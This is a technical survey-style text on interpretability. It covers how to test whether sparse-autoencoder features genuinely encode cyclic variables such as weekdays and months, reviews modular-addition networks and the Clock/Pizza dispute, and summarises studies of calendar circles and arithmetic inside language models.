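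Scoring units on single prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the prompts aren't independent. The best of 16,384 noise units would score only about 0.13 on 140 independent prompts, but here the 20 prompts about Monday all contain the word "Monday". If a unit has an arbitrary but stable response to each of the seven day names, the prompts supply only seven independent values, however many templates are added. *Improved Statistical Methods Enable Greater Sensitivity in Rhythm Detection for Genome-Wide Data* found that, for a fixed number of samples, repeating measurements at the same times of day detects rhythms in gene activity better than adding more times. But repeats only help with measurement noise, and reducing the effect of arbitrary responses to particular words requires more phases.

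SAE activations are not normally distributed, which can make fairly high chance scores more common and very high ones rarer. If a unit is equally active on exactly three of the 140 prompts, chosen at random, there is about a one in eight chance that those prompts fall on three consecutive days. The unit then scores 0.84 on the averages, a score that only 2.5% of normal noise units exceed. But a unit active on three days or fewer cannot score above 0.87, while normal noise can reach 0.99. Features are also correlated. If many of them respond to the same words, a dictionary of 16,384 features contains far fewer independent chances of a high score.

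### Shuffling labels and keeping the maximum

A permutation test can use the activations as they are, including their zeros and correlations. The researcher shuffles the time labels, refits every unit with the shuffled labels, and records the highest R² in the dictionary. Repeating this several hundred times shows how high the best score goes when the labels carry no information. A unit passes at the 5% level if its R² with the true labels is higher than 95% of these maxima. Each shuffle must apply to all units to preserve the correlations between them.

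Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used this kind of test in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, though not for a cyclic variable. They looked for features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, that separate its answers to introspective questions from its answers to practical ones, such as how to make tomato soup. They split the answers at random 200 times and recorded the largest difference in mean activation among about 32,000 features each time. To test whether the ranking was stable, they also resampled the answers 500 times and counted how often each feature stayed in the top 50.

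Shuffling day labels across individual prompts tests whether a unit varies with the day, so even a unit that responds only to Monday passes easily. Testing whether the order of the week matters requires shuffling whole days, for example by relabeling all the Monday prompts as Thursday. Seven days have 5,040 possible orders, but rotating or reversing the week leaves the periodic fit unchanged, so only 360 orders are distinct. No single unit can therefore get a p-value below 1/360, or about 0.003.

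This limit rules out some standard corrections. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which controls the chance of even one false discovery, would accept no units unless at least one had a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it with ordinary t-tests on 24,576 features of GPT-2 small, and prefers a strict method because someone has to interpret each significant feature by hand. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the expected share of false discoveries among the units that pass. *VFUSE* (2026) applies it to 12,288 features from models of protein structure. With shuffled weekdays and a 5% limit, no units would pass this method unless at least 911 had the smallest possible p-value.

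*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that correlating features with labels has a serious multiple-testing problem, and proposes knockoffs as a remedy. These are synthetic copies that keep the features' correlations with one another but have no link of their own to the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if its association with the label is clearly stronger than its copy's.

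Shuffling whole weekdays also produces high maxima, because if thousands of units have arbitrary preferences among the seven names, some unit will score about 0.99 in almost any order of the week. Counting the units above 0.9 in the true order and in each of the other 359 distinct orders is probably more informative than comparing maxima. Months are easier to test, because 12 values have almost 20 million distinct orders and the chance maximum is lower. The mouse liver meta-analysis shows why such a count is useful. It found 13 genes with rhythms shorter than 24 hours in at least four of six studies, but randomly permuting the periods gave a median of 16.

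### New templates and rival curves

The top-ranked units are partly there by luck, so their scores will usually fall on new data. To measure how much, the researcher selects units and estimates a, b and c on some templates, then computes R² on the held-out templates without refitting. This R² is negative if the fitted wave predicts the held-out activations worse than their mean does. Dropping units with low held-out scores removes those that ranked high because of a few stray activations.

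The split has to keep all seven versions of a template on the same side. *VFUSE* shows how a looser split can inflate scores. Its best classifier for virulent proteins had an AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation) of 0.877 on randomly chosen test proteins, but 0.817 on whole clusters of related proteins that were absent from training.

Held-out templates don't rule out units that respond to particular words in an arbitrary pattern. If a unit's responses to the seven day names happen to follow a wave, they will do so in every sentence that uses those names. The test prompts therefore need to refer to the days in other ways, such as "lundi" or "the day after Sunday". For hours, the researcher can fit the wave to even hours and test it on odd ones.

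A wave may also seem to fit best only because it wasn't compared with strong alternatives. The social media study compares its cosinor with a model that contains only the mean, and a weekend detector would pass that test too. Stricter tests compare the wave with a straight line from Monday to Sunday, a weekend/weekday split, and a one-hot model with a free value for each day. The ramp and the weekend detector both have a periodic fit of about 0.65, but the line fits the ramp perfectly and the split fits the weekend detector perfectly. A perfect wave scores at most 0.66 with the line and 0.65 with the split, so either comparison can rule out a unit that is not a wave without rejecting one that is.

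The one-hot model's R² on held-out prompts estimates how much of a unit's variation the day can explain in any form. If the one-hot model scores 0.50 and the wave scores 0.48, nearly all the variation explained by the day follows one cycle per week. If the one-hot model scores 0.50 but the wave scores only 0.17, the unit may well be a one-day detector. Comparing the two on the prompts used for fitting would favor the one-hot model, which has seven coefficients while the wave has three. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) includes a null baseline in its harmonic analysis of an image network for a similar reason.

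### Words, digits and positions

Some units that don't encode time still pass the tests with shuffling and new templates, because they respond to regular properties of the text. For example, a unit that responds to hours written with one digit has a periodic fit of 0.78 over 24 hours, well above the chance maximum, because the hours from 0 to 9 are neighbours on the circle. Writing "09:00" doesn't help much, because another unit could respond to the leading zero. Spelling the hours out, or using a 12-hour clock with "am" and "pm", separates the digits from the phase.

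Word frequency can vary with the calendar too. If a corpus mentions summer months more often than winter ones, a unit that tracks word frequency will show an annual wave, much like the spectral peaks that Fu and colleagues found in plain number counts. One control is to add the logarithm of each word's frequency to the encoding regression and check how much the cosine and sine still explain. This works better for hours than for weekdays, because with only seven weekdays, a fourth coefficient leaves three residual degrees of freedom.

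Some models split a long month name into several tokens, which shifts the position of every later word. Gupta and colleagues avoided this in natural text by taking 49,678 excerpts of exactly 16 tokens that end in a weekday. For comparison, they used excerpts of the same length that end in another capitalised word. They also replaced each final weekday with the other six, giving seven sequences that differ only in the day. Units that respond only to position or topic can't vary across these sequences, though units that respond to one particular name still can.

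### Other seeds, other directions and untrained models

Even a well-controlled ranking describes only one autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with those of a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Google's Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a close match after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Autoencoders trained on far less data than the reference often reconstructed activations nearly as well. A claim about a particular feature may therefore fail in a second autoencoder that reconstructs the activations equally well.

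Counts of high-scoring units can vary just as much. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) trained networks on a simulated navigation task and counted "grid-like" units, which respond at regularly spaced places, by applying a threshold to a periodicity score. The main network had 58 such units, while ten networks with other random seeds had 30 on average, with a standard deviation of 19. All ten developed some periodic units, so the qualitative finding held.

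Repeating the whole ranking with each seed tests whether the count and the range of scores are stable, and it doesn't require matching features across seeds. A claim about a particular feature does require matching it to a feature from another seed, and the matching needs its own control. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) randomly reassigns the matches, giving each feature another feature's partner, and finds that no pair then passes its test. It also repeats its comparison on a second, non-overlapping sample of 128 features per autoencoder.

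Comparing SAE features with other units from the same model shows whether the autoencoder is responsible for the fit. If the seven weekday averages in the residual stream form a perfect circle, every direction not at right angles to the circle's plane has a periodic fit of 1 on the averages, even a random one, because projecting a circle onto a line gives a cosine. Raw neurons could score highly for the same reason. A high-scoring SAE feature would then be evidence about the residual stream, but only weak evidence that the autoencoder has isolated weekdays.

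Published comparisons suggest that this control matters. *VFUSE* found that SAE features consistently outperformed raw activations at only one block of one model, by 0.054 AUROC. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. When a classifier could use five features, these partly frozen autoencoders were only 3–8% behind fully trained ones.

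A further control replaces the trained language model with an untrained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models, a family of open language models, and on copies with random weights. A second language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used that explanation to judge which words in a text activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. Results were near chance when each occurrence of a word got a new random vector. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer models.

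Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. They didn't measure periodic fits, but an untrained model evidently preserves enough information about words for an autoencoder to find a feature for "Tuesday". If the untrained model's ranking has as many high scores as the trained model's, word identity may be enough to explain them. Randomising everything except the trained embeddings also shows whether the pattern was already there before the first layer.

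Training doesn't always improve a readout. *When, Not How Much* (2026) compared six forecasting models with randomised copies. One model, Timer, did slightly worse than its randomised copy on a dataset of shop sales. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) showed object-recognition networks simulated views of a room. Many units met the standard criteria for head-direction cells and other spatial cells, even in untrained networks. Luo and colleagues then ranked the units by these criteria, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained linear decoders on the rest. The decoders could still recover location and direction, and removing the top units did about as little harm as removing the same number at random.

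## Modular addition: a network whose periodic neurons were confirmed

Researchers understand few networks well enough to check a periodic fit against what the units do. The best-known exceptions are small transformers trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network gets its answers and tested their account by altering its activations. Most of its neurons followed a single frequency. Researchers have since disputed the algorithm but still accept the finding about single-frequency neurons.

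### The task and the algorithm

The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 112, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. Each number is represented by an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicates that 112 is next to 0. The transformer has one layer, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 512 MLP neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

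The trained network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, so the point goes around k times as a runs through its 113 values. The main network's five "key frequencies" are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which are high harmonics of a cycle of length 113. At frequency 14, for example, a number's neighbours on the circle are the numbers 8 above and 8 below it, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost one full turn. A search limited to the first harmonic, the usual choice for weekdays, would find almost nothing here.

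Two trigonometric identities convert the angles of a and b into the angle of their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A sum above 112 needs no special treatment, because subtracting a full turn from an angle gives the same point on the circle.

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and the highest logit wins. A third identity provides the scores:

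cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output layer only needs a weighted sum of two numbers the network has already computed. The result is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other. But a single frequency leaves little margin. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 and −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores separates it clearly from the correct answer. Adding the scores from five frequencies leaves one high peak, at the correct answer.

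### From weights to single neurons

Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies in the network's weights. A Fourier transform of the numbers' embeddings had sizeable components at only six frequencies. Five of these also appeared in the matrix that maps neuron activations to logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, reproduced that matrix with an error below 0.55% of its norm. When the researchers projected the neurons' activations onto each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93–98% of the variance in the result.

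They then fitted each neuron separately, using a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of wa and wb. This extends the encoding regression to two inputs by including waves in a and in b, as well as products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), one key frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The output weights were consistent with this grouping. For instance, the weights from the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 to the logits consisted almost entirely of a cosine and a sine of that frequency.

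Chance could not produce such scores. If the activations were independent noise on all 12,769 pairs, the best of the 2,560 combinations of a neuron and a key frequency would score about 0.002. A harder test is to compare against neurons with an arbitrary but fixed response to each value of a. The best of many such neurons scores about 0.99 on seven weekdays, but with 113 values the best of 2,560 would probably score below 0.2.

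Random directions in the residual stream are also less likely to give a single-frequency wave here than they are for a single circle, where almost any direction gives a perfect one. This network has five circles with different frequencies, and a random direction mixes them. If the circles carried equal variance, only about one random direction in 400 would have more than 85% of its variance at one frequency. The high scores therefore show both that the frequencies are present and that the neurons separate them.

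### Removing and keeping frequencies

Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network's computation with the fitted waves and measured the loss to test whether the waves were enough for the task.

| Change to the main network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the neurons' waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
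| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten key directions in the neurons' activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove these ten directions | 5.27 |

The first replacement tests the single-neuron fits most directly. A fit of 0.85 leaves 15% of a neuron's variance unexplained, and that remainder could have affected the network's output. Discarding it raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

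Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss, probably because the other components were mostly noise or leftovers from memorisation.

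Four networks trained from other random seeds showed the same pattern, each with three or four key frequencies, which differed between seeds. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

The same ablations also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss throughout training with only the key frequencies left in the logits, and it began to fall well before the ordinary test loss. The periodic mechanism was therefore forming while the network still appeared only to memorise. The sudden improvement in test loss came later, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised solution.

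### Why the fits could be trusted

The researchers could run the network on every possible input, which can't be done with a language model because nobody can list every sentence that mentions, for example, Monday. Each value of a occurred equally often with each value of b, so the choice of inputs could not create a false periodic pattern. There was also no surrounding sentence to vary with the number.

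The researchers got the frequencies from the weights, so they did not have to search the neurons for whichever period gave the best score. They also reported the share of all neurons that passed, whereas feature rankings usually report only the top few. The interventions had the effect that the fits predicted.

Even on this task, the predicted cosines fit some networks less well, though those networks were almost perfectly accurate. Networks trained with 20% dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, used eight or nine key frequencies. They answered about 99.6% of test pairs correctly, but the predicted cosines explained only 71–74% of the variance in their logits. Another network, trained on 80% of the pairs, was more than 99.95% accurate, but the cosines explained only 64% of its logit variance.

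### Disputes over the algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and concluded that some used a different method. They called the method of adding angles the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. Both start with numbers as points on circles, but the Pizza takes the midpoint between the points for the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1 o'clock. The midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7, so that line identifies the sum.

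The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoints of 10 and 4 and of 11 and 5 are both at the centre, although the sums are 2 o'clock and 4 o'clock. The Pizza's logits are the Clock's multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for nearly opposite inputs. Using several frequencies compensates, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a network with constant attention, accuracy was 32.8% when keeping only one circle and 91.4% when keeping three.

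Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with that network's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. If they had tested only the Clock formula, 75% might have seemed like reasonable support for it. In a network with ordinary attention, the logits for correct answers depended much less on a − b than they did in that network, as the Clock formula predicts.

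McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that such differences are variations on one general method. In this method, each neuron is active only for numbers that are close together on its own circle, which narrows down the answer, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it down further. They tested networks with one to four layers and fitted the neurons' inputs before ReLU. In the first layer, the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b was enough to fit these inputs, whereas Nanda and colleagues had also needed products of waves.

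The two results can be reconciled because ReLU creates products of waves from a sum of waves. Suppose a neuron's input is cos x + cos y, where x and y are the angles of the two numbers. After ReLU, the two plain waves explain about 74% of the output's variance and products of waves explain another 22%. A degree-2 polynomial fitted to the activation would therefore have an R² of about 0.96, even though the input contains no products. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that such units are enough for the task. If each ReLU unit has one frequency and two random phases, and its output weights follow a cosine shifted by the sum of those phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as units are added.

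Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and rejected the division between Clock and Pizza. They analysed all the neurons of one frequency together, including those in trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds of network, the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. They concluded that the Clock does not occur naturally. But the disc describes the inputs to the first layer of neurons, whereas much of the earlier evidence came from the logits. Finding the disc in both networks does not by itself explain why the logits depended on a − b so much more in one than in the other.

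The periodic fits show which frequency a neuron follows, but both methods use neurons that follow one frequency, so the fits could not have settled this dispute. Telling the methods apart required measurements of many neurons or of the output.

Other architectures trained on the task have similar periodic structure. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) fitted waves in a + b to the last layer of a recurrent network with relative errors below 1%. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the products of sines and cosines in a model that receives the two numbers as images and generates an image of their sum.

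Extending the algorithm to other operations has been more contentious. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed a version for finite groups, such as the reorderings of a set of objects. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated its experiments on reorderings of five and six objects and reached different conclusions about what the networks had learned.

### Sparse autoencoders on the same task

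The neurons of a modular-addition network are fixed once training ends, but SAE features also depend on how the SAE is trained. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu measured how much these features vary between random seeds on a mod-113 transformer. For each decoder direction in one dictionary, Liu found the most similar direction in the other, then averaged the cosine similarities. Random dictionaries also score above zero, since every direction has many candidates to match, so Liu compared the results with the score for random dictionaries.

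Reconstruction loss stopped improving by about epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds still agreed no better than random ones. With TopK autoencoders, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random score. Ending training around epoch 20 would therefore have produced a dictionary that another seed would not reproduce.

An early peak in agreement can also be misleading. Restarting inactive features during training raised the agreement score to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the score later fell below that of autoencoders trained without restarts. Liu attributes the peak to the training procedure rather than to any structure the autoencoders had learned.

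This instability also affects a ranking by periodic fit. A feature from an SAE trained for 20 epochs might follow a key frequency almost perfectly and still have no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed, even though the network uses that frequency. Even a score of 0.73 corresponds to an angle of about 43° between directions. That score is an average over the dictionary, however, and the features that follow key frequencies could be more stable than the rest.

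The periodic fit depends on when a feature is active, so similar decoder directions are not enough either. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that longer training raised agreement between decoders, but agreement between activations lagged behind. The natural check is to match features across seeds and compare their tuning curves on the same inputs.

The problem also occurs in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found both unstable features and a large stable subset in autoencoders trained on GPT-2. The stable share collapsed when GPT-2's weights were replaced with random ones, but automatically written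 explanations of the features could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found with random Pythia models. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal failures that are not apparent from the explanations.

For a cyclic variable, repeating the ranking with other seeds is a fair test only if every autoencoder has trained well past the point where reconstruction levels off. If the top features differ across seeds but their decoder directions always span the same plane, the plane is the reproducible result. In the mod-113 network, researchers can also check that plane against the planes of the key frequencies in the embeddings.

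## Weekday and month circles found in language models

Researchers could read the relevant frequencies from the weights of the modular addition network. But a language model represents much more than the calendar, so Engels and colleagues first had to find its weekday and month circles. They searched groups of SAE features for these circles, then tested whether two larger models use such circles to answer questions like which day comes four days after Friday. Later researchers also found the circles in a closely related model, but concluded that it does the addition in ordinary decimal numbers.

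### From groups of features to a circle

The search starts with the decoder directions. Features that together rebuild one circle have decoder directions in the same plane, and neighbours on the circle have similar directions. For example, if seven directions are evenly spaced around a plane, each has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with its neighbours but −0.90 with the two almost opposite it. Linking each direction to its nearest neighbours can therefore group all the features that form the circle.

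For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used an existing layer 7 autoencoder and divided its roughly 25,000 features into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which groups features using all their pairwise similarities. For Mistral 7B, they trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on three of the 32 layers. That was too many features for spectral clustering, so they linked each feature to the two most similar ones, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This produced about 2,700 clusters for layer 8. The weekday cluster stayed intact when the similarity threshold changed moderately, but it merged with everything else at low thresholds and broke up into single features at high ones.

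They then ran text through the language model and the autoencoder, set the activation of every feature outside one cluster to zero, and decoded the remaining activations. They ignored tokens that activated no features in the cluster. Each remaining token gives a point representing only the cluster's contribution. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which points vary most, reduces these points to a few dimensions for plotting.

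In GPT-2's weekday cluster, the first principal component follows how strongly the cluster responds to a token. The second and third contain a ring with the seven days in calendar order. Stronger responses lie further from the centre, so the full shape resembles a cone. The months form a similar ring. In a third cluster, the years of the 20th century run in order around a circle in the third and fourth components, even though years don't repeat. Mistral also has rings for days and months. These include a few other words, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

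A person picked these clusters from a large number of plots, so the rings could be due to luck. Michaud, a co-author, wrote in an online discussion that the team plotted the 500 GPT-2 clusters with the most similar features, and he listed twelve that might have interesting structure. Among about 2,000 Mistral clusters, only the days and months clearly stood out. However, seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 distinct orders, and twelve months in almost 20 million, and only one order in each case matches the calendar. Choosing the best of several planes might occasionally produce a weekday ring by chance, but it is very unlikely to produce a month ring, and both rings appeared in two separate models.

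### Two indices for features that need a plane

Two unrelated features also fill a plane when plotted together, so a two-dimensional plot doesn't prove that a model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or never active together, like features that respond to different dog breeds.

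Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so two indices measure how close a cloud of points f comes to them. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information between the two parts and the minimum is over all rotations. Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles and estimated the information on a grid of 40 by 40 cells. A score of zero means that some rotation makes the parts independent. The mixture index is

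M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c, and ε is 0.1. This is the largest share of the points that fits into a narrow straight band. The band's half-width is a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from its centre line. A high value suggests that one part of the feature is often zero. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high S and a low M.

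Each index detects a case that the other misses. A round, bell-shaped cloud has a mixture index of only about 0.08, but its separability index is 0. Two features that are never active together, each active on half of the tokens with widely varying strength, form an L. Their separability index is about 1 bit, but their mixture index is at least 0.5, because one arm of the L always fits into a band. Seven equally common points at the exact corners of a heptagon would have a separability index of 1.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.29, since no line passes through more than two corners.

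Engels and colleagues measured a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475 in the plane of GPT-2's weekday ring. These values are closer to the L's than to the heptagon's. A likely reason is that tokens with weak activations lie near the centre of the ring, where one band can hold many of them. The absolute scores are therefore weaker evidence for a circle than the plot is.

To rank the clusters, Engels and colleagues averaged each index over up to four planes per cluster and multiplied S by 1 − M. Among the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A second formula, which combined each cluster's ranks on the two indices, put weekdays 8th, years 12th and months 105th. Neither index uses the order of the days, so swapping the labels for Tuesday and Friday would not change the scores. The ranking can shorten the search for circles, but a person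 still has to identify them.

### One weekday feature or ten

Larger sparse autoencoders divide the calendar among more features. In a GPT-2 autoencoder with 768 features, a single feature responds strongly to all seven days. An autoencoder with 98,304 features has ten weekday features, of which three respond to every day and seven to one day each. Researchers call this feature splitting. A single month feature likewise splits into features for separate months.

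The order of the week is in these features' decoder directions. In a plane fitted to the directions of the single-day features, features for the same day lie close together even when they come from autoencoders of different sizes. The general weekday feature from the smallest autoencoder lies near the middle. When a text mentions Tuesday, the Tuesday feature moves the reconstruction to Tuesday's place on the ring. A ranking by periodic fit doesn't detect this arrangement because it uses only the activations, which don't have to follow a wave across the week. A perfectly reliable single-day feature has a periodic fit of 1/3, and the fit of a general weekday feature depends on small differences in its activation between days.

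Calendar years split less neatly into individual features, and only the largest GPT-2 autoencoders have more than a few features for single years. Most year features respond to a range of years, or to a pattern such as the start and end of each decade. With these broader features included, the first two principal components of the decoder directions put the years in order around the plane. Features for people and events fall into rough historical order at the same angles, with Saddam Hussein before Barack Obama and Obama before Donald Trump. However, "medieval" and "fascism" end up at about the same date.

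Proving that a variable is cyclic requires showing that its values are in order around a plane and that the last value is next to the first, as Sunday is to Monday. Order alone is not enough, because the years also appear in order around a plane but are not cyclic.

### Changing the day inside the model

Engels and colleagues wrote 49 weekday prompts and 144 month prompts to test whether models use the circles. The weekday prompts, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", combine each starting day with an offset of one to seven days. The month prompts combine each starting month with an offset of one to twelve months. The model's answer is the day or month name with the highest logit.

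| Model | Correct weekday answers (of 49) | Correct month answers (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both the weekday and month circles but does no better than guessing on weekday and month arithmetic, so a clear circle does not show that a model can calculate with it. The two larger models also failed when the same problems were written in symbols, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

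The larger models made different kinds of errors. Of Mistral's 37 wrong answers, 30 were one day or one month too early. Mistral also missed all seven prompts about the day seven days ahead, where the answer is the starting day. This would be surprising if Mistral worked by turning an angle, because seven days are a full turn. Llama 3 8B gave 20 wrong weekday answers, and 18 of them were Tuesday or Thursday.

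Engels and colleagues next looked for the circle at the token that names the starting day or month. At each layer they reduced the activations to their first five principal components, then fitted a regression, which they call a circular probe, to predict the cosine and sine of the phase from these components. For weekdays, a good fit would be weak evidence by itself, because the regression would have an expected R² of about 5/6 even if the average activations for the seven days had random positions in the five dimensions. For months, the expected R² would be about 5/11.

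The stronger evidence comes from changing the activation during a run. Engels and colleagues moved the activation within the probe's plane to the point given by the cosine and sine of a different starting day, without copying anything from a run on that day. Outside the plane, they replaced the activation with its average over all prompts to remove other traces of the original day. Each prompt had six alternative days or eleven alternative months, which gave 294 weekday and 1,584 month interventions for each model and layer.

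They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day, so a negative result means the model now gives the new answer a higher logit. For comparison, they replaced the whole activation with one from a run on the new day, replaced only its first five principal components, or replaced the whole activation with the average.

In the early layers of both models, setting the position on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the entire 4,096-dimensional activation, and usually more than replacing the five principal components. The second comparison isn't quite fair, because the five-component version left the rest of the original activation in place, where it could still indicate the old day. The effect of all the interventions faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the final token.

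The circular probe was specific to these prompts, so Engels and colleagues repeated the test with the weekday plane from Mistral's SAE cluster at layer 8, fitting only the positions of the days within it. The average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the original probe at the same layer. When they applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the SAE version reached −2.32, but the original reached 0.03 and no longer shifted the answer to the new day. The SAE plane was therefore more robust to the change of layer than the probe trained for the purpose, even though the autoencoder had learned its features without weekday labels.

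In another test, Engels and colleagues moved the activation at layer 5 of Mistral to points on and off the circle, using 21 distances from the centre and 100 angles. They conclude from the model's answers that the angle encodes the starting day. They also report that phrases such as "very late on Monday" fall between the days, which would make the circle continuous. But seven linear detectors, one for each day, would also divide the plane into seven sectors. The test shows that later layers can read the day from the angle, but not that they add angles.

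### A circle for the answer

The answer is harder to see than the starting day. The model produces the answer at the final token, where the activations also vary with the starting day and the number of days. PCA alone shows no obvious ring there.

Engels and colleagues therefore used regression to remove the separate effects of the two inputs, the starting day and the number of days. They predicted the activations from a one-hot code for each input, then subtracted the prediction. On a complete grid of 49 prompts, this removes everything that depends on either input separately. It leaves a wave in their sum unchanged, because cos(α + β), where α and β are the angles for the two inputs, averages to zero when either angle runs through the full circle.

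At layer 25 of Mistral, the first two principal components of what remained formed a very clear ring, ordered by the answer. If the model represented the seven answers with unrelated codes, the variance would be spread over six dimensions and the days would be in order only by chance. Across layers 17 to 29, a circle for the answer developed and explained a growing share of the variance.

The same regression helped to locate the calculation. For most of the attention heads with a large effect on the result, adding the answer to the regression explained little extra variance before layer 25. These heads mainly passed on the inputs, which suggests that the MLPs compute the answer. Engels and colleagues propose that these MLPs may use the Clock or the Pizza method. However, a ring at the end of the calculation doesn't show which method the model used, because it could have computed the answer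 in another way and then written it in circular form.

### Addition in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, argue that this happens in Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of one of the two models. In their account, the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. They used prompts about months, weekdays and hours, with steps of up to two full cycles, and plain sums such as "6+8=".

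They used distributed alignment search to locate the calculation. This method trains a small set of directions for one variable, such as the starting month, so that copying the activation along those directions from one prompt to another changes only that variable. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce the answer December.

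At the final token, just before the MLP of layer 18, copying either the starting value or the number of steps worked for 93–99% of test pairs. Just after that MLP, the two inputs were no longer cleanly separable, but copying the answer worked for 85–98% of pairs. Plain addition also produced its result at this layer, although its inputs were less separable before the MLP.

Feucht and colleagues then copied results between tasks. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a month prompt at layer 18 made the model answer February. Such transfers succeeded about as often as the model answers comparable month prompts correctly, and the success rate was at least 40% for all three calendar tasks. Copying from a month prompt into a plain sum made the model output the full total, without wrapping it around the calendar cycle, in more than 60% of cases, counting totals that were exactly 100 too high as correct.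 The model never answered these sums with a month.

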